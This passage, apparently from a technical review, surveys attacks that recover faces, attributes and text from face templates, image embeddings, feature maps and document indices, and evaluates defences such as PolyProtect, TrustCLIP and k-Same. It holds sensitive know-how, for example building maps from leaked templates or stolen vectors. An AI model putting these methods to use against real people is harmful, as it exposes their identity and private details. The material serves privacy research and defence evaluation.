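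People can also often recognise the reconstructed faces. In an online survey by Shen and colleagues with 156 valid responses, participants picked the right original out of four for 91.8% of the LBFTI reconstructions, compared with 25% for guessing. But the three wrong options were random LFW photos, so participants could often rule some out by sex or age.

Wang and colleagues gave ten participants a harder task, using strangers chosen to look like the target. Participants picked the right person out of three about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When shown a reconstruction and a photo, they said both showed the same person 71.5% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because people also say yes to some strangers who look alike. The study is small, but it attacked PartialFace, a model designed to resist reconstruction.

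### Templates from an encoder the attacker never saw

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can run the encoder that made the template. Someone who steals templates from a server may not know which encoder that was, and attacks trained on a single encoder fail on templates from a different one. When Shen and colleagues gave four earlier attacks templates from other encoders, face recognition systems set to a 1% false-acceptance rate accepted about 1% of the reconstructed faces, the same rate as for strangers' faces.

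The GMoE-FTI attack uses five networks, each trained on a different type of encoder. Another network estimates which type a template resembles, and the attack combines the five outputs accordingly. On templates from seven encoders unseen in training, 35% to 47% of the reconstructions matched the original photo at a false match rate of 1%, and 25% to 37% did at 0.1%. Fewer reconstructions matched other photos of the same person, with 19% to 21% matching at the 1% rate and 15% to 17% at 0.1%.

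These figures are far above chance, which is surprising given the example of Anna and Ben. If an encoder had rotated its whole arrangement arbitrarily, no map learned from other encoders could undo the rotation. The tested encoders may therefore have something in common, such as training photos or starting weights. An encoder that a company trained from scratch might resist this attack better. That advantage would disappear once the attacker could run the encoder, or had enough of its templates paired with photos of the same people. A leaked database with names could supply such pairs.

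### Match scores instead of templates

An operator can also reveal a template without its database being stolen. Some services let anyone submit a photo and return a score for how closely it matches an enrolled person. In the two-number example, a face with the embedding (1, 0) would score 0.6 against Anna's template and a face with (0, 1) would score 0.8, which together give the template (0.6, 0.8).

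Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but an attacker doesn't need a separate score for each. Kim and colleagues submitted 100 faces chosen to cover the directions in which faces differ most, estimated the hidden template from the scores and drew a face from the estimate. On Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, 92.8% of the drawn faces passed at a confidence score of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of queries reached 0.33% in their tests. On three open-source systems that differed from their own encoder, between 33% and 89% of the drawn faces passed at a false-match rate of one in a million.

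The drawn faces looked unlike the targets, even when they scored higher than a real second photo. This attack therefore shows that identity information survives a very strict threshold, but not that the attacker learns what the person looks like.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, started from an average face and repeatedly adjusted it in whichever direction raised the score, using about 40,000 scores per face. A second recognition system then judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same person, with a reconstruction in place of one real photo. On LFW, the second system was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 99.2% for real photos and 50% for guessing.

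Hiding the scores would stop outsiders, but Kim and colleagues point out that insiders may still see them. In one of their tests, against an encoder designed to judge similarity differently from public ones, the success rate at one in a million fell to 0.13%. This design doesn't help if an attacker has both a stolen template and access to the encoder, because they can then train a map for that encoder.

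### Sex, age and ethnicity

Facial properties that change little from one photo to the next can help an encoder tell people apart, so its embeddings are likely to retain them. Han and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Terhörst and colleagues, who extracted demographic information and social traits from face embeddings. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) lists sex, race, age and hair colour among the attributes researchers have extracted.

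The test is the same as for hashes, except that the classifier learns from embeddings. The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 70% of a gym's members are men, always answering "man" is right 70% of the time.

This attack works without a gallery or names. A person with a million stolen templates could sort them by apparent ethnicity, which might be enough to single out a group for harassment. The attack is less useful in a search for one individual. Most of the ten wrong candidates in the earlier example probably have the same sex as the target already, because the encoder matched them to the target using the same features.

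Embeddings also keep some information they should discard, such as facial expression, which can change within a second and so doesn't help in recognising someone. When Han and colleagues deleted 10% to 30% of the numbers in a template, two older attacks still produced faces with the right sex, age and expression. A reconstructed smile could, however, come from the generator's learned tendency to draw smiling faces.

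### Protected templates

People can't replace their face after a leak as they would a password. Researchers have therefore designed ways to transform a template with a key before storing it. Such a scheme normally has to meet three requirements:

- It must be irreversible, so that nobody can recover the original embedding or a likeness of the person.
- It must be unlinkable, so that nobody can tell whether two protected templates with different keys belong to the same person.
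- It must be renewable, so that the service can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one for the same face.

There is also a limit to how much information a scheme can destroy, because the service must still recognise its users. Renewal is of little use without irreversibility, because an attacker who has recovered the embedding can still use it to search for the person's other photos after the key is changed.

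Another approach is to compare templates while they stay encrypted, but then someone has to hold the decryption key. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ruled this out for a system that identifies recipients of humanitarian aid, because it needed too much computation and nobody could guarantee that the key would be stored safely in a volatile setting. They chose a scheme called PolyProtect instead.

### How PolyProtect works

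PolyProtect replaces groups of five consecutive numbers in the embedding with a single number each:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The person's key consists of five coefficients c, which are nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50, and five exponents e, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. Neighbouring groups can share up to four numbers. From a 512-number embedding, PolyProtect produces 103 numbers without overlap and 508 with the largest overlap. More overlap makes recognition more accurate because it preserves more of the embedding, but it also gives an attacker more equations for the 512 unknowns.

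The strength of the protection depends on the key. Numbers in a normalised embedding are typically around 0.04, and high powers of such numbers are tiny. For example, the numbers 0.05, −0.04, 0.03, 0.06 and −0.02, with coefficients 10, −20, 5, 30 and −40 and exponents 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, give a result of 0.825. The second number contributes 0.8 of that because its exponent is 1, so anyone who knew the key could estimate that number fairly accurately from the result. If its coefficient were 1 instead of −20, the result would be about −0.015, and the other numbers would hide the second number much better.

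Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues therefore developed a method for choosing keys that make inversion harder. They tested it against an attacker who uses a numerical solver to search for the embedding. They replaced the original solver, which minimised Euclidean distance, with one based on cosine similarity that recovered embeddings more easily. Against this stronger solver, the chosen keys gave significantly better protection than random ones, and the amount of overlap made much less difference. But they define their worst case as the strongest attack found so far, so the result doesn't guarantee protection against a better one.

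*Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (2021), which introduced PolyProtect, assumed a fully informed attacker. This is sensible because a service may store the key near the templates. The paper reports almost complete unlinkability, particularly with carefully selected keys. However, several protected templates made from the same embedding increased the chance of recovering it, because each one adds equations that the attacker can use. One template without overlap gives 103 equations, and five with different keys give 515, which is more than the 512 unknowns. Every renewal could therefore help an attacker who has kept the old templates, at least if the service reuses the same enrolment photo.

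Giving each person their own key also complicates searches, because a service trying to identify someone doesn't yet know whose key to apply. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026) examines the use of one key for a whole system. A shared key makes searching simple, but a single leak exposes the key used for everyone.

### Attacks on protected templates

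Han and colleagues tested PolyProtect and two other schemes, MLP-Hash and SlerpFace. MLP-Hash uses the key to fill a small neural network with random weights, passes the embedding through it and turns the output into bits. It works much like the keyed perceptual hash described earlier, with a network in place of the random lists. SlerpFace treats the embedding as a point on a sphere and moves it part of the way towards a random point. If the two points start at right angles and the embedding moves halfway, its cosine similarity to the original is about 0.71. In this plain form, someone who knew the random point and how far the embedding had moved could move it back.

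They retrained their map on protected templates from the HFCF encoder and kept the rest of the attack the same. The table shows how many of the drawn faces each of the four judges accepted, again at a false-acceptance rate of 1%.

| Template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, without the map | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| Unprotected, with the map | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
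| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |

MLP-Hash did worst, but Han and colleagues gave every user the same key, whereas its designers intended a separate key for each user. The attacker could therefore train on thousands of examples made with the victim's key. The result suggests that using one key for everybody is risky, but it is much weaker evidence about MLP-Hash used as designed.

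With PolyProtect, each person in the test had their own key, and the map received only the protected template. Three of the judges accepted little more than they did without the map, while MobileFace accepted half of the faces. This could be a real leak that only one judge detects, or the map may have learned nothing from the protected templates. In that case it would return the average embedding, because that minimises the squared error, and the generator would draw much the same typical face for everyone. A lenient judge might match that face to many people, as with the master faces described earlier. Running the attack on other people's protected templates would distinguish the two explanations. The SlerpFace result is open to the same doubt.

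None of these figures, including the 5.6% in the table, covers a thief who takes the whole server, including the PolyProtect key and the template. Han and colleagues tested an attacker who doesn't use the key, whereas PolyProtect's designers tested one who knows it.

### Partial templates

Some services split each template between servers so that a single break-in exposes only part of it. Han and colleagues tested how much a partial template reveals by deleting numbers from IRSE50 templates and filling the gaps with zeros. With half of the numbers, their method could still draw the general structure of the face. With less than 30%, the drawn faces had visible flaws, but the ArcFace judge still accepted 32.5% of them, compared with 76.1% for complete templates and 9.1% without the map.

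A partial template can also identify someone even if nobody draws a face from it. If the information is spread evenly, a template with a share q of its numbers has a cosine similarity of √q to the complete one. Half of the numbers give 0.71, and 30% give 0.55, which is about the threshold Kim and colleagues set for one false match in a million. A different photo of the person would score lower, but an attacker with the enrolment photo could confirm a match from less than a third of the template. Splitting the template protects the person only if each part is meaningless by itself, for example because the service first adds random numbers to the template and stores those random numbers on the other server.

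## Testing general image embeddings and feature maps

A face template should contain little beyond who the person is, but a general image embedding describes the whole scene, so it can reveal where someone was and what was around them. Suppose an app lets people search their photos by typing words. The phone computes an embedding of every photo and uploads only the embeddings, and the company tells users their photos never leave the phone. One photo shows a hospital letter on a kitchen table.

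What the company can learn about a photo depends largely on whether the phone uploads a single list of numbers, called a vector, or a grid of such lists, called a feature map. A search index usually holds one vector per photo, which mostly keeps the photo's meaning, such as that it shows a kitchen. Some systems need a feature map, for example when a server finishes a computation that the phone started, or when a language model answers questions about the picture. A feature map also keeps the layout, with separate numbers for the table, the chairs and the letter.

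A grid also holds far more numbers than a single vector. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, give the example of a CLIP network that turns a 224 by 224 pixel photo into a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position. The grid has 150,528 numbers, which is as many as the photo has colour values and 196 times as many as a single vector of 768 numbers.

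### What a single vector reveals

The easiest way to attack a search index is to run searches on it. If the embeddings come from CLIP, anyone who has them and a copy of CLIP can type "hospital letter" or "wheelchair" and list the photos that match best. This is attribute inference without any training, and it works as well for someone who stole the embeddings as the search does for ordinary users.

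A thief who can't run the matching text encoder has to take a detour. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, tested one that they call SLImE. It has five steps:

1. The attacker takes the everyday photos in COCO, which come with captions, and splits the captions into short tags such as "wooden table".
2. A public version of CLIP computes embeddings of the photos and the tags, and the attacker trains a small network to rank tags by how well they fit a photo.
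3. The attacker obtains some photos together with their embeddings from the victim's system, computes CLIP embeddings of the same photos, and calculates a table of weights W that converts one kind of embedding into the other.
4. The attacker multiplies a leaked embedding by W and retrieves the ten tags that fit the result best.
5. A language model writes captions from those tags.

Step 3 uses least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to points:

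W = (VᵀV)⁻¹ VᵀA

Each row of V is the victim's embedding of one photo, and the same row of A is the attacker's embedding of that photo. Two pairs of embeddings were enough to find the exact rule in the earlier example with Anna and Ben, but real encoders are related only approximately, so more pairs improve the fit. If the victim uses a commercial embedding service, the attacker can pay for embeddings of public photos.

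Chen and colleagues attacked embeddings from Google's Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP. The attack rarely found the exact tags. Its F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved tags that were correct with the share of correct tags that it retrieved, stayed below 0.25. The score rose to as much as 0.8 when they also counted a tag as found if the attack had retrieved one of the 50 tags closest to it in meaning.

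The score of 0.8 was measured against the 30 tags that the attacker's own CLIP retrieves for the same photo. Scores against the tags from the human captions were much lower. With 50 neighbours for each of the 30 tags, up to 1,500 tags would count as right. The result therefore shows that the conversion loses little, but not that the tags describe the photo well.

### Captions and the single leaked sample

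Chen and colleagues mainly used Rouge-L to score the captions. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both captions in the same order, with gaps allowed. If both captions have the same length, the score is the percentage of each caption's words that are in that series. With W calculated from 10,000 pairs of embeddings, the attack recovered nearly half of the reference content by this measure.

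In that comparison, a language model that had seen the true tags wrote the reference captions. Against captions written by people, the attack scored only between 10 and 30, depending on the embedding and the number of pairs. Captions that the same model wrote from the true tags scored 54 against the human ones, so even perfect tags would not bring the attack's score near 100.

Captions also score well without containing anything specific. "A man is standing in a room" and "a woman is sitting in a kitchen" share four of their seven words in the same order ("a, is, in, a"), which gives a Rouge-L of 57 even though the person, activity and place all differ. Each generated caption is scored against whichever of the photo's reference captions it matches best, which makes it easier for a generic caption to score well.

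This matters for the paper's most alarming claim. With a single pair of embeddings, Rouge-L already exceeded 20, and Chen and colleagues concluded that embeddings are vulnerable even when only one data point leaks. But their own formula shows that one pair can't reveal anything specific about another photo. Suppose v is the victim's embedding of the one known photo, a is the attacker's embedding of it, and both have length 1. The formula, with the standard substitute for an inverse that doesn't exist here, then turns any leaked embedding e into

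(e · v) a

which is a multiplied by a single number. In the example, an attacker who knows only Anna's pair would convert Ben's embedding into 0.96 times Anna's. Once scaled to length 1, the two are identical. Every leaked photo therefore gets the same vector or its exact opposite, and so nearly always the same tags. A score of just over 20 is roughly what an attacker would get by giving every photo the same caption.

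Chen and colleagues don't report a score for a fixed caption, or for the attack run on a different photo's embedding. Either score would have shown how much of the result came from the leaked embedding. The increase from about 20 to nearly 50 with 10,000 pairs is still good evidence of a leak, because a fixed caption's score wouldn't improve as W gets better.

They also tested the attack on photos unlike those in COCO. They used nocaps, a captioned collection that includes objects missing from COCO, and compared the results with human captions.

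| Embedding | Numbers per photo | Rouge-L, photos similar to COCO | Rouge-L, photos unlike COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1,408 | 38.2 | 35.0 |
| Cohere | 1,536 | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| CLIP | 768 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| Nomic | 768 | 34.9 | 32.1 |

Keeping the encoder secret gave Gemini and Cohere no advantage over CLIP and Nomic, which anyone can download. Scores are higher on nocaps than on COCO even though the nocaps photos are less familiar, probably because nocaps has more reference captions per photo. Scores from different collections therefore can't be compared directly.

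In one of their examples, people described a kitchen as having a wooden table, black chairs, metal shelves and track lighting. From its Gemini embedding, the attack retrieved tags such as "kitchen table", "open kitchen" and "apartment kitchen", and the language model wrote that the kitchen had a lot of counter space. The tags and description got the type of room right but left out the shelves and the black chairs. An image generator then drew a rough picture from the converted embedding. Like the original, it had a table, chairs, cabinets, a window, a sink and a lamp, but it also had a potted plant and a stove that an image-reading model hadn't listed for the original. Most kitchens have a table and a sink, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

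For the photo with the hospital letter, a single vector would probably reveal the kitchen and perhaps the paper on the table, but it is much less likely to reveal what the letter says.

According to Chen and colleagues, *LeakyCLIP* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to rebuild pictures from CLIP embeddings, and the results match the originals in meaning. It tries to recover CLIP's own training data, so it mainly concerns people whose photos were in that data, and only indirectly a user whose embedding leaks from an index. Matching in meaning is also a loose standard, since a convincing picture of a different kitchen would meet it.

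### Vectors that survive deletion

When a user deletes an uploaded photo, many vector databases mark its vector as deleted but leave it in the file. They do this because a search moves towards the best match by following links between each vector and its nearest neighbours, and removing a vector would break those links.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 text embeddings in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned these 500, but the researchers could read all of them from the index file, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. In a third system, Weaviate, the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, but the researchers couldn't extract the vectors, so the evidence there is only indirect.

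They then tested images, using public research collections rather than real users' photos. They computed CLIP embeddings of 4,324 photos of 158 people from LFW, deleted 158 of the embeddings and recovered them from the file. A classifier compared each one with its five nearest neighbours among the embeddings still in use, and identified the right person for 99.17% of the recovered embeddings, against 0.63% for random guessing.

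Chakraborttii and colleagues re-identified people but didn't reconstruct their faces. Their classifier needed other labelled photos of the same people in the database. Someone who had deleted every photo of themselves would be harder to name this way, although a thief could compare the vectors with photos from elsewhere.

In a second test, a classifier correctly identified the tissue type of all 50 deleted microscope images. There were only two types, so guessing would be right half the time. Embeddings from encoders specialised in medical images also survived deletion, but they were nearly identical, so the classifiers couldn't separate the classes and the researchers learned nothing useful from them.

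Their remedy is to encrypt the deleted vectors and destroy the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. This works only if no copy of the key remains, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk. A backup from before the deletion would also still contain the unencrypted vectors. Anyone judging a service's promise to delete embeddings therefore has to ask about files and backups as well as search results.

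### Rebuilding a photo from a feature map

The earlier example of a camera that sends feature maps to a server instead of pictures is what engineers call split inference.

A feature map with as many numbers as the photo doesn't necessarily contain the whole photo, because some of the numbers may be redundant. Allakhverdov and colleagues measured how much remains by training a network to rebuild 115,000 COCO photos from their feature maps, then testing it on other photos. They compared two encoders with the same architecture, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures. The pictures rebuilt from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes. Developers may therefore unintentionally make feature maps more revealing while trying to improve them for ordinary use.

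Feature maps also keep colour, which PDQ and PhotoDNA discard. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that one fixed rotation of the numbers in a feature map swapped red and blue in the rebuilt picture. The encoder must therefore store colour in a regular way that a simple network can decode.

Perera and colleagues showed how good the rebuilt pictures can be. Their attacker needs only black-box access to the encoder. They ran the encoder on 68,410 public photos and trained an image generator on the resulting pairs of photos and feature maps. With one encoder, this training took about 56 hours on a single data-centre graphics card. They tested the generator on 4,474 other photos of 512 by 512 pixels.

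They report the pixel error as PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

At 20 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 25 brightness levels out of 255, and each additional 6 decibels halves that error. If the brightness of photos has a standard deviation of 64 levels, which is plausible, two simple baselines are always guessing the same medium grey, which gives about 12 decibels, and guessing an unrelated photo, which gives about 9.

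| Encoder | What it learned from | PSNR | LPIPS | Same CLIP label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | labelled photos | 20.8 | 0.171 | 80.6% |
| Swin | labelled photos | 21.3 | 0.159 | 81.4% |
| DINOv3 | photos without labels | 20.6 | 0.193 | 79.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | photos with text | 20.2 | 0.197 | 79.3% |
| PE-Spatial | photos with text | 21.8 | 0.154 | 81.2% |

All five are far above the baseline, and CLIP recognised the same thing in about four out of five rebuilt pictures as in the originals. The choice between these encoders makes little difference to privacy. Running the method for one step instead of 20 returns roughly the average of the possible photos. On ConvNeXt, this gave a better PSNR (21.9) but a much worse LPIPS (0.421), as expected for a blurred picture.

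Perera and colleagues present this as a useful feature. A security guard could view the scene behind an alarm, or the operator could run new software on the rebuilt pictures without changing the cameras. But it also lets the operator obtain pictures of the people filmed and later use them for purposes nobody mentioned when installing the camera.

They also tested feature maps that the device had altered before sending them. The device used either DISCO, a defence that removes part of the features to hide private content, or very strong JPEG compression, which engineers use to save bandwidth. They retrained the attack on the altered features in each case.

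| ConvNeXt features | Loss in the network's accuracy | PSNR | LPIPS | Object-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | none | 20.8 | 0.171 | 65.9 |
| DISCO | 2.0 points | 18.7 | 0.227 | 60.2 |
| strong JPEG | 0.8 points | 16.8 | 0.353 | 37.7 |

The object-finding score measures how well another model finds the same objects in the rebuilt pictures as in the originals. DISCO barely reduced it. Ordinary compression, which wasn't designed for privacy, hid much more and reduced the network's accuracy less. Neither brought the PSNR down to the baseline, and with both, the rebuilt pictures still showed many of the original objects.

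### Reading text from a document index

Text is a harder test of image reconstruction than scenery, because a generator can invent a plausible chair but not the right account number. A reconstruction of a kitchen photo would reveal little if the letter on the table stayed unreadable.

Some search systems for scanned documents store a grid of vectors for each page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, attacked one that keeps a vector of 320 numbers for every patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 1,241 vectors per page. They assumed that the thief has only the stored vectors and doesn't know which encoder produced them. By comparing the vectors with those of 13 public encoders, they identified the right encoder in all 26,000 attempts. They then trained an image generator on 682,818 public pages and had it redraw 2,000 pages from other sources.

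They ran text recognition software on the redrawn pages and counted how many of the original words appeared. They also used each redrawn page as a search query and checked whether the original ranked first among 19,252 pages.

| Attack | Words recovered | Numbers, names and acronyms recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| generator without the vectors | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| most similar training page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
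| generator with the vectors | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |

The middle row is a strong baseline, because almost a quarter of the words on a page also occur on some similar public page. The attack's gain over this baseline is about 24 percentage points for words and about 30 points for numbers and names, which matter more for privacy. The search result also doesn't depend on the attacked encoder, since an unrelated encoder ranked 97.7% of the originals first.

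Liu and colleagues also drew pages twice from the same vectors. The two versions agreed with each other about as much as with the original. They would have agreed with each other more if the generator had kept inventing the same words, so the shared words must come mostly from the original. In one statistical table that the researchers picked as an example, 59 of 60 numbers were right. The remaining errors tend to change or repeat a digit, and a wrong digit looks as sharp as a right one, so a thief with a single redrawn bank statement couldn't be sure of any particular figure.

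A second encoder leaked less. The original page still ranked first 70.2% of the time, but the redrawn pages contained only 7.9% of the words, below the baseline of 22.3%. The attack's smaller training set doesn't explain this, because an attack on the first encoder with the same smaller set recovered 55.5% of the words. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which property of the encoder made the difference.

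They tried two simple protections. One was to store the vectors of each page in random order, which doesn't affect the search. At first this seemed to work, as only 8.4% of words were recovered and 3.8% of originals ranked first. But each vector still contained traces of its place on the page. After they trained a network to put the vectors back in order, 93.5% of the originals ranked first again. Word recovery rose only to 23.1%, about the level of the baseline, probably because redrawing readable words requires more exact positions than making the page recognisable.

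Merging similar vectors worked better. With a third as many vectors, the search kept 99.2% of its quality, and the attack recovered 7.6% of the words and ranked 1.1% of the originals first. That is still about 200 times chance, so the merged vectors reveal something about the page. Liu and colleagues didn't try to work out where merged vectors came from, and they leave that attack as an open question. Merging also doesn't prevent a candidate test, since anyone with a copy of the document can compute its vectors and compare them.

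### Models with and without a vision encoder

Most models that answer questions about pictures pass the picture through a vision encoder before the language model. Some newer ones have no encoder and convert each patch of pixels almost directly into the language model's input. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), Zhou, Wu and Jiang argue that leaving out the encoder removes an accidental privacy protection.

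Their attacker can read these internal numbers but not the photo, which is realistic because operators often cache the numbers to save computation or copy them into logs. The test pages showed random five-character access codes, which a language model can't guess from context. For each model, the researchers trained one network to redraw the page and another to read the code.

| Model | Vision encoder | Codes read, first test | Codes read, larger test |
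|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | no | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | no | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | not tested | 0 of 48 |

In the models with an encoder, the attack could find where the code was but not read it. InternVL's grid has 1,048,576 values and Gemma 4's has 1,013,760, so the number of values doesn't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues could no longer read any codes after averaging neighbouring positions in Gemma 4's grid, but they still could when they kept every position and stored fewer numbers at each. Adding noise or rounding the numbers didn't stop the attack either. The number of positions across each letter matters most, which fits the effect of merging vectors in the document index.

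The zeros are weaker evidence than the high scores because the attacker trained on only 96 pages in the first test and 192 in the larger one. Liu and colleagues trained on nearly 700,000 pages and recovered text from the output of a model built on Qwen3-VL. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the document index has about 1,241 positions per page and the Qwen3-VL grid that Zhou and colleagues attacked has 60. Still, the Liu result shows that a vision encoder doesn't prevent text recovery in general. Recovery may only require a finer grid and a better-trained attacker. A company shouldn't count on the encoder to keep the hospital letter private, and it should be especially careful with the caches and logs of models that have no encoder.

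### Training features against an attacker

Developers can also train features to be hard to invert. *TrustCLIP* does this for CLIP's feature maps by adding a small network between CLIP and whatever uses its output. In Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, this network changes the numbers z at each position to

P(z) = z + f(z)

where f starts out as zero, so the features are unchanged at first. An image generator that already knows how to rebuild photos from CLIP features plays the attacker. Training then minimises

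L = task error − λ · reconstruction error

The minus sign rewards changes that make the generator's pictures worse, and the first term penalises changes that make the features less useful. The number λ sets the balance between them. The generator stays fixed during this training.

The main test uses photos of 397 kinds of places. A simple classifier named the right kind for 83.4% of the photos with unprotected features and 82.8% with protected features at λ = 1. The protection lowered the generator's PSNR from 13.6 to 10.6. It also raised the DreamSim distance between the rebuilt and original pictures, which measures how different they look to people, from 0.21 to 0.80. Random noise that changed the features by the same amount reduced the classifier's accuracy to 12.5% and raised DreamSim only to 0.64. The training evidently changes the features in ways that hurt the generator much more than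 the classifier.

TrustCLIP makes reconstruction harder but leaves attribute inference nearly as easy as before. On portraits, face detection software found a face in 70.2% of the pictures rebuilt from unprotected features and 19.8% of those rebuilt from protected ones. But a classifier could still read hair colour directly from the protected features with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for unprotected ones. The places in the main test include hospital rooms, bedrooms and jail cells, and the method is designed so that a classifier can still recognise them.

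The method reduces accuracy more when a language model has to answer detailed questions. On one benchmark, scores fell by about 11% on tasks such as counting and reading text, and by about 2% on recognising objects and scenes. The protection was also weaker, with DreamSim rising from 0.32 to 0.39 in the main results and to between 0.42 and 0.43 in the appendix. Athanasiou and colleagues don't explain the difference. A stronger version raised DreamSim to about 0.6 but made the answers noticeably worse.

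### Why resisting one attacker doesn't bound the next

Training against a fixed attacker can defeat that attacker without removing any information from the features. For example, if the small network multiplied every number by −1, a generator trained on the original features would produce nonsense, but a new generator trained on the changed features would work as well as the old one did on the originals.

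Athanasiou and colleagues therefore retrained their generator on the protected features, which is the right check. Its PSNR rose only from 10.6 to 11.0, still well below the 13.6 for unprotected features. Larger generators and longer training helped little. These results make it unlikely that TrustCLIP just scrambles the features for one particular generator, but they show only that this type of attack had reached its limit.

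They also tested a different type of attack, a plain decoder with about 10 million parameters that outputs a picture in one pass and played no part in training the defence. It did better than the retrained generator, reaching a PSNR of 13.8 on protected features and 14.4 on unprotected ones. The protection increased the decoder's squared error by only about 16%, compared with about 80% for the generator. The decoder's PSNR on protected features was even slightly higher than the generator's on unprotected ones, partly because plain decoders return averages, which have a smaller pixel error.

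Athanasiou and colleagues count the plain decoder as a failed attack because its pictures were poor, but they were almost as poor without the defence, so they are no evidence that the defence removed much information. The third attacker, a larger generator, had never trained on protected features, so its failure also shows little about how much information the defence removed.

They also appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that no calculation on the features can yield more information about the photo than the features contain. If x is the photo, z the protected features and G(z) the rebuilt picture, then

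I(x; G(z)) ≤ I(x; z)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. The theorem is correct, but it points the wrong way for a defender. Testing an attack gives an estimate of the left side. A user needs an upper limit for the right side, and a small value on the left is compatible with a large one on the right.

The training doesn't force the right side to be small, either. If f(z) were half of z, the protected features would be 1.5 times the originals, and dividing by 1.5 would restore them exactly. A real f is more complicated, but the sum z + f(z) can still be reversible, particularly if f changes slowly as z changes. An attacker who had the small network could then recover the original CLIP features and use any existing attack on them. Athanasiou and colleagues don't report whether their trained network is reversible.

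Several defences have looked strong against one attack and weak against another, including the shuffled document index and the "privacy-preserving" face templates that mostly withstood MAP2V. On features protected by DISCO, an older inversion method had an LPIPS of 0.462 and the method by Perera and colleagues had 0.227, where a lower score means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

A company that relies on such a defence should therefore say which attackers it tested, whether each of them trained on the protected features, and how their results compare with those of the best attack on unprotected features. It should also repeat the test as attacks improve, since features copied today can be attacked later. A limit that holds for every attacker has to come from a calculation rather than a test, and usually requires adding random noise of a known size.

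## Testing photos with blurred, pixelated or replaced faces

A perceptual hash hides the picture but lets people find copies of it, whereas a photo with a blurred face shows the picture and should hide only the person's identity. Suppose a support group for people with an illness posts a photo of its summer party with the members' faces blurred. The group will probably check the blurring by eye, but an attacker can use a program that recognises faces people can't.

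The simplest methods change pixels. Pixelation, or mosaicing, divides the face into squares and fills each with its average colour. With squares two pixels wide, a row with brightness values 200, 180, 60, 40 becomes 190, 190, 50, 50. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If the pixel counts for half and each neighbour for a quarter, the same row becomes 195, 155, 85, 45 (each end pixel stands in for its missing neighbour). Masking paints over part or all of the face in one colour. Two other kinds of method replace the face, one with an average of several people's faces and the other with a face that an image generator draws.

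### Averaging similar faces

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, wanted a method whose protection they could prove. Their k-Same algorithm, which also appeared as a journal article in 2005, starts from a set with one photo of each person:

1. Pick a face and find the k − 1 faces in the set that look most like it.
2. Average these k faces.
3. Publish the average k times, once in place of each original.
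4. Remove the k originals from the set and repeat. The last group may be larger.

The k published faces are identical, so no program, even one invented later, can tell which of the k people a given copy stands for. The chance of picking the right person is at most 1/k, or 20% if k is 5. In tests with 805 faces, recognition rates stayed below this limit.

The proof fails if the set contains two photos of one person. Suppose the support group uses k = 2 for photos of two parties, and the software averages Anna's face with Ben's in the first and with Carla's in the second. If someone can tell from a distinctive bag that both pictures show the same person, and works out which two faces were averaged in each, they know that it is Anna, because only she belongs to both pairs.

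Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, add that nobody can extend the set after the first run, or easily split it, without losing the guarantee. They therefore averaged each face with k − 1 similar faces from a separate collection of strangers. This works for any number of photos, but it loses the guarantee, because if the attacker's list of candidates includes none of the strangers, only one of the k people in each average is on it.

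### Recognising faces that people can't

An attacker can train a neural network to name the person in a pixelated photo, using known photos of each candidate pixelated in the same way. A pixelated face looks anonymous to people because they are used to seeing faces in full detail and have no practice with 14 by 14 coloured squares.

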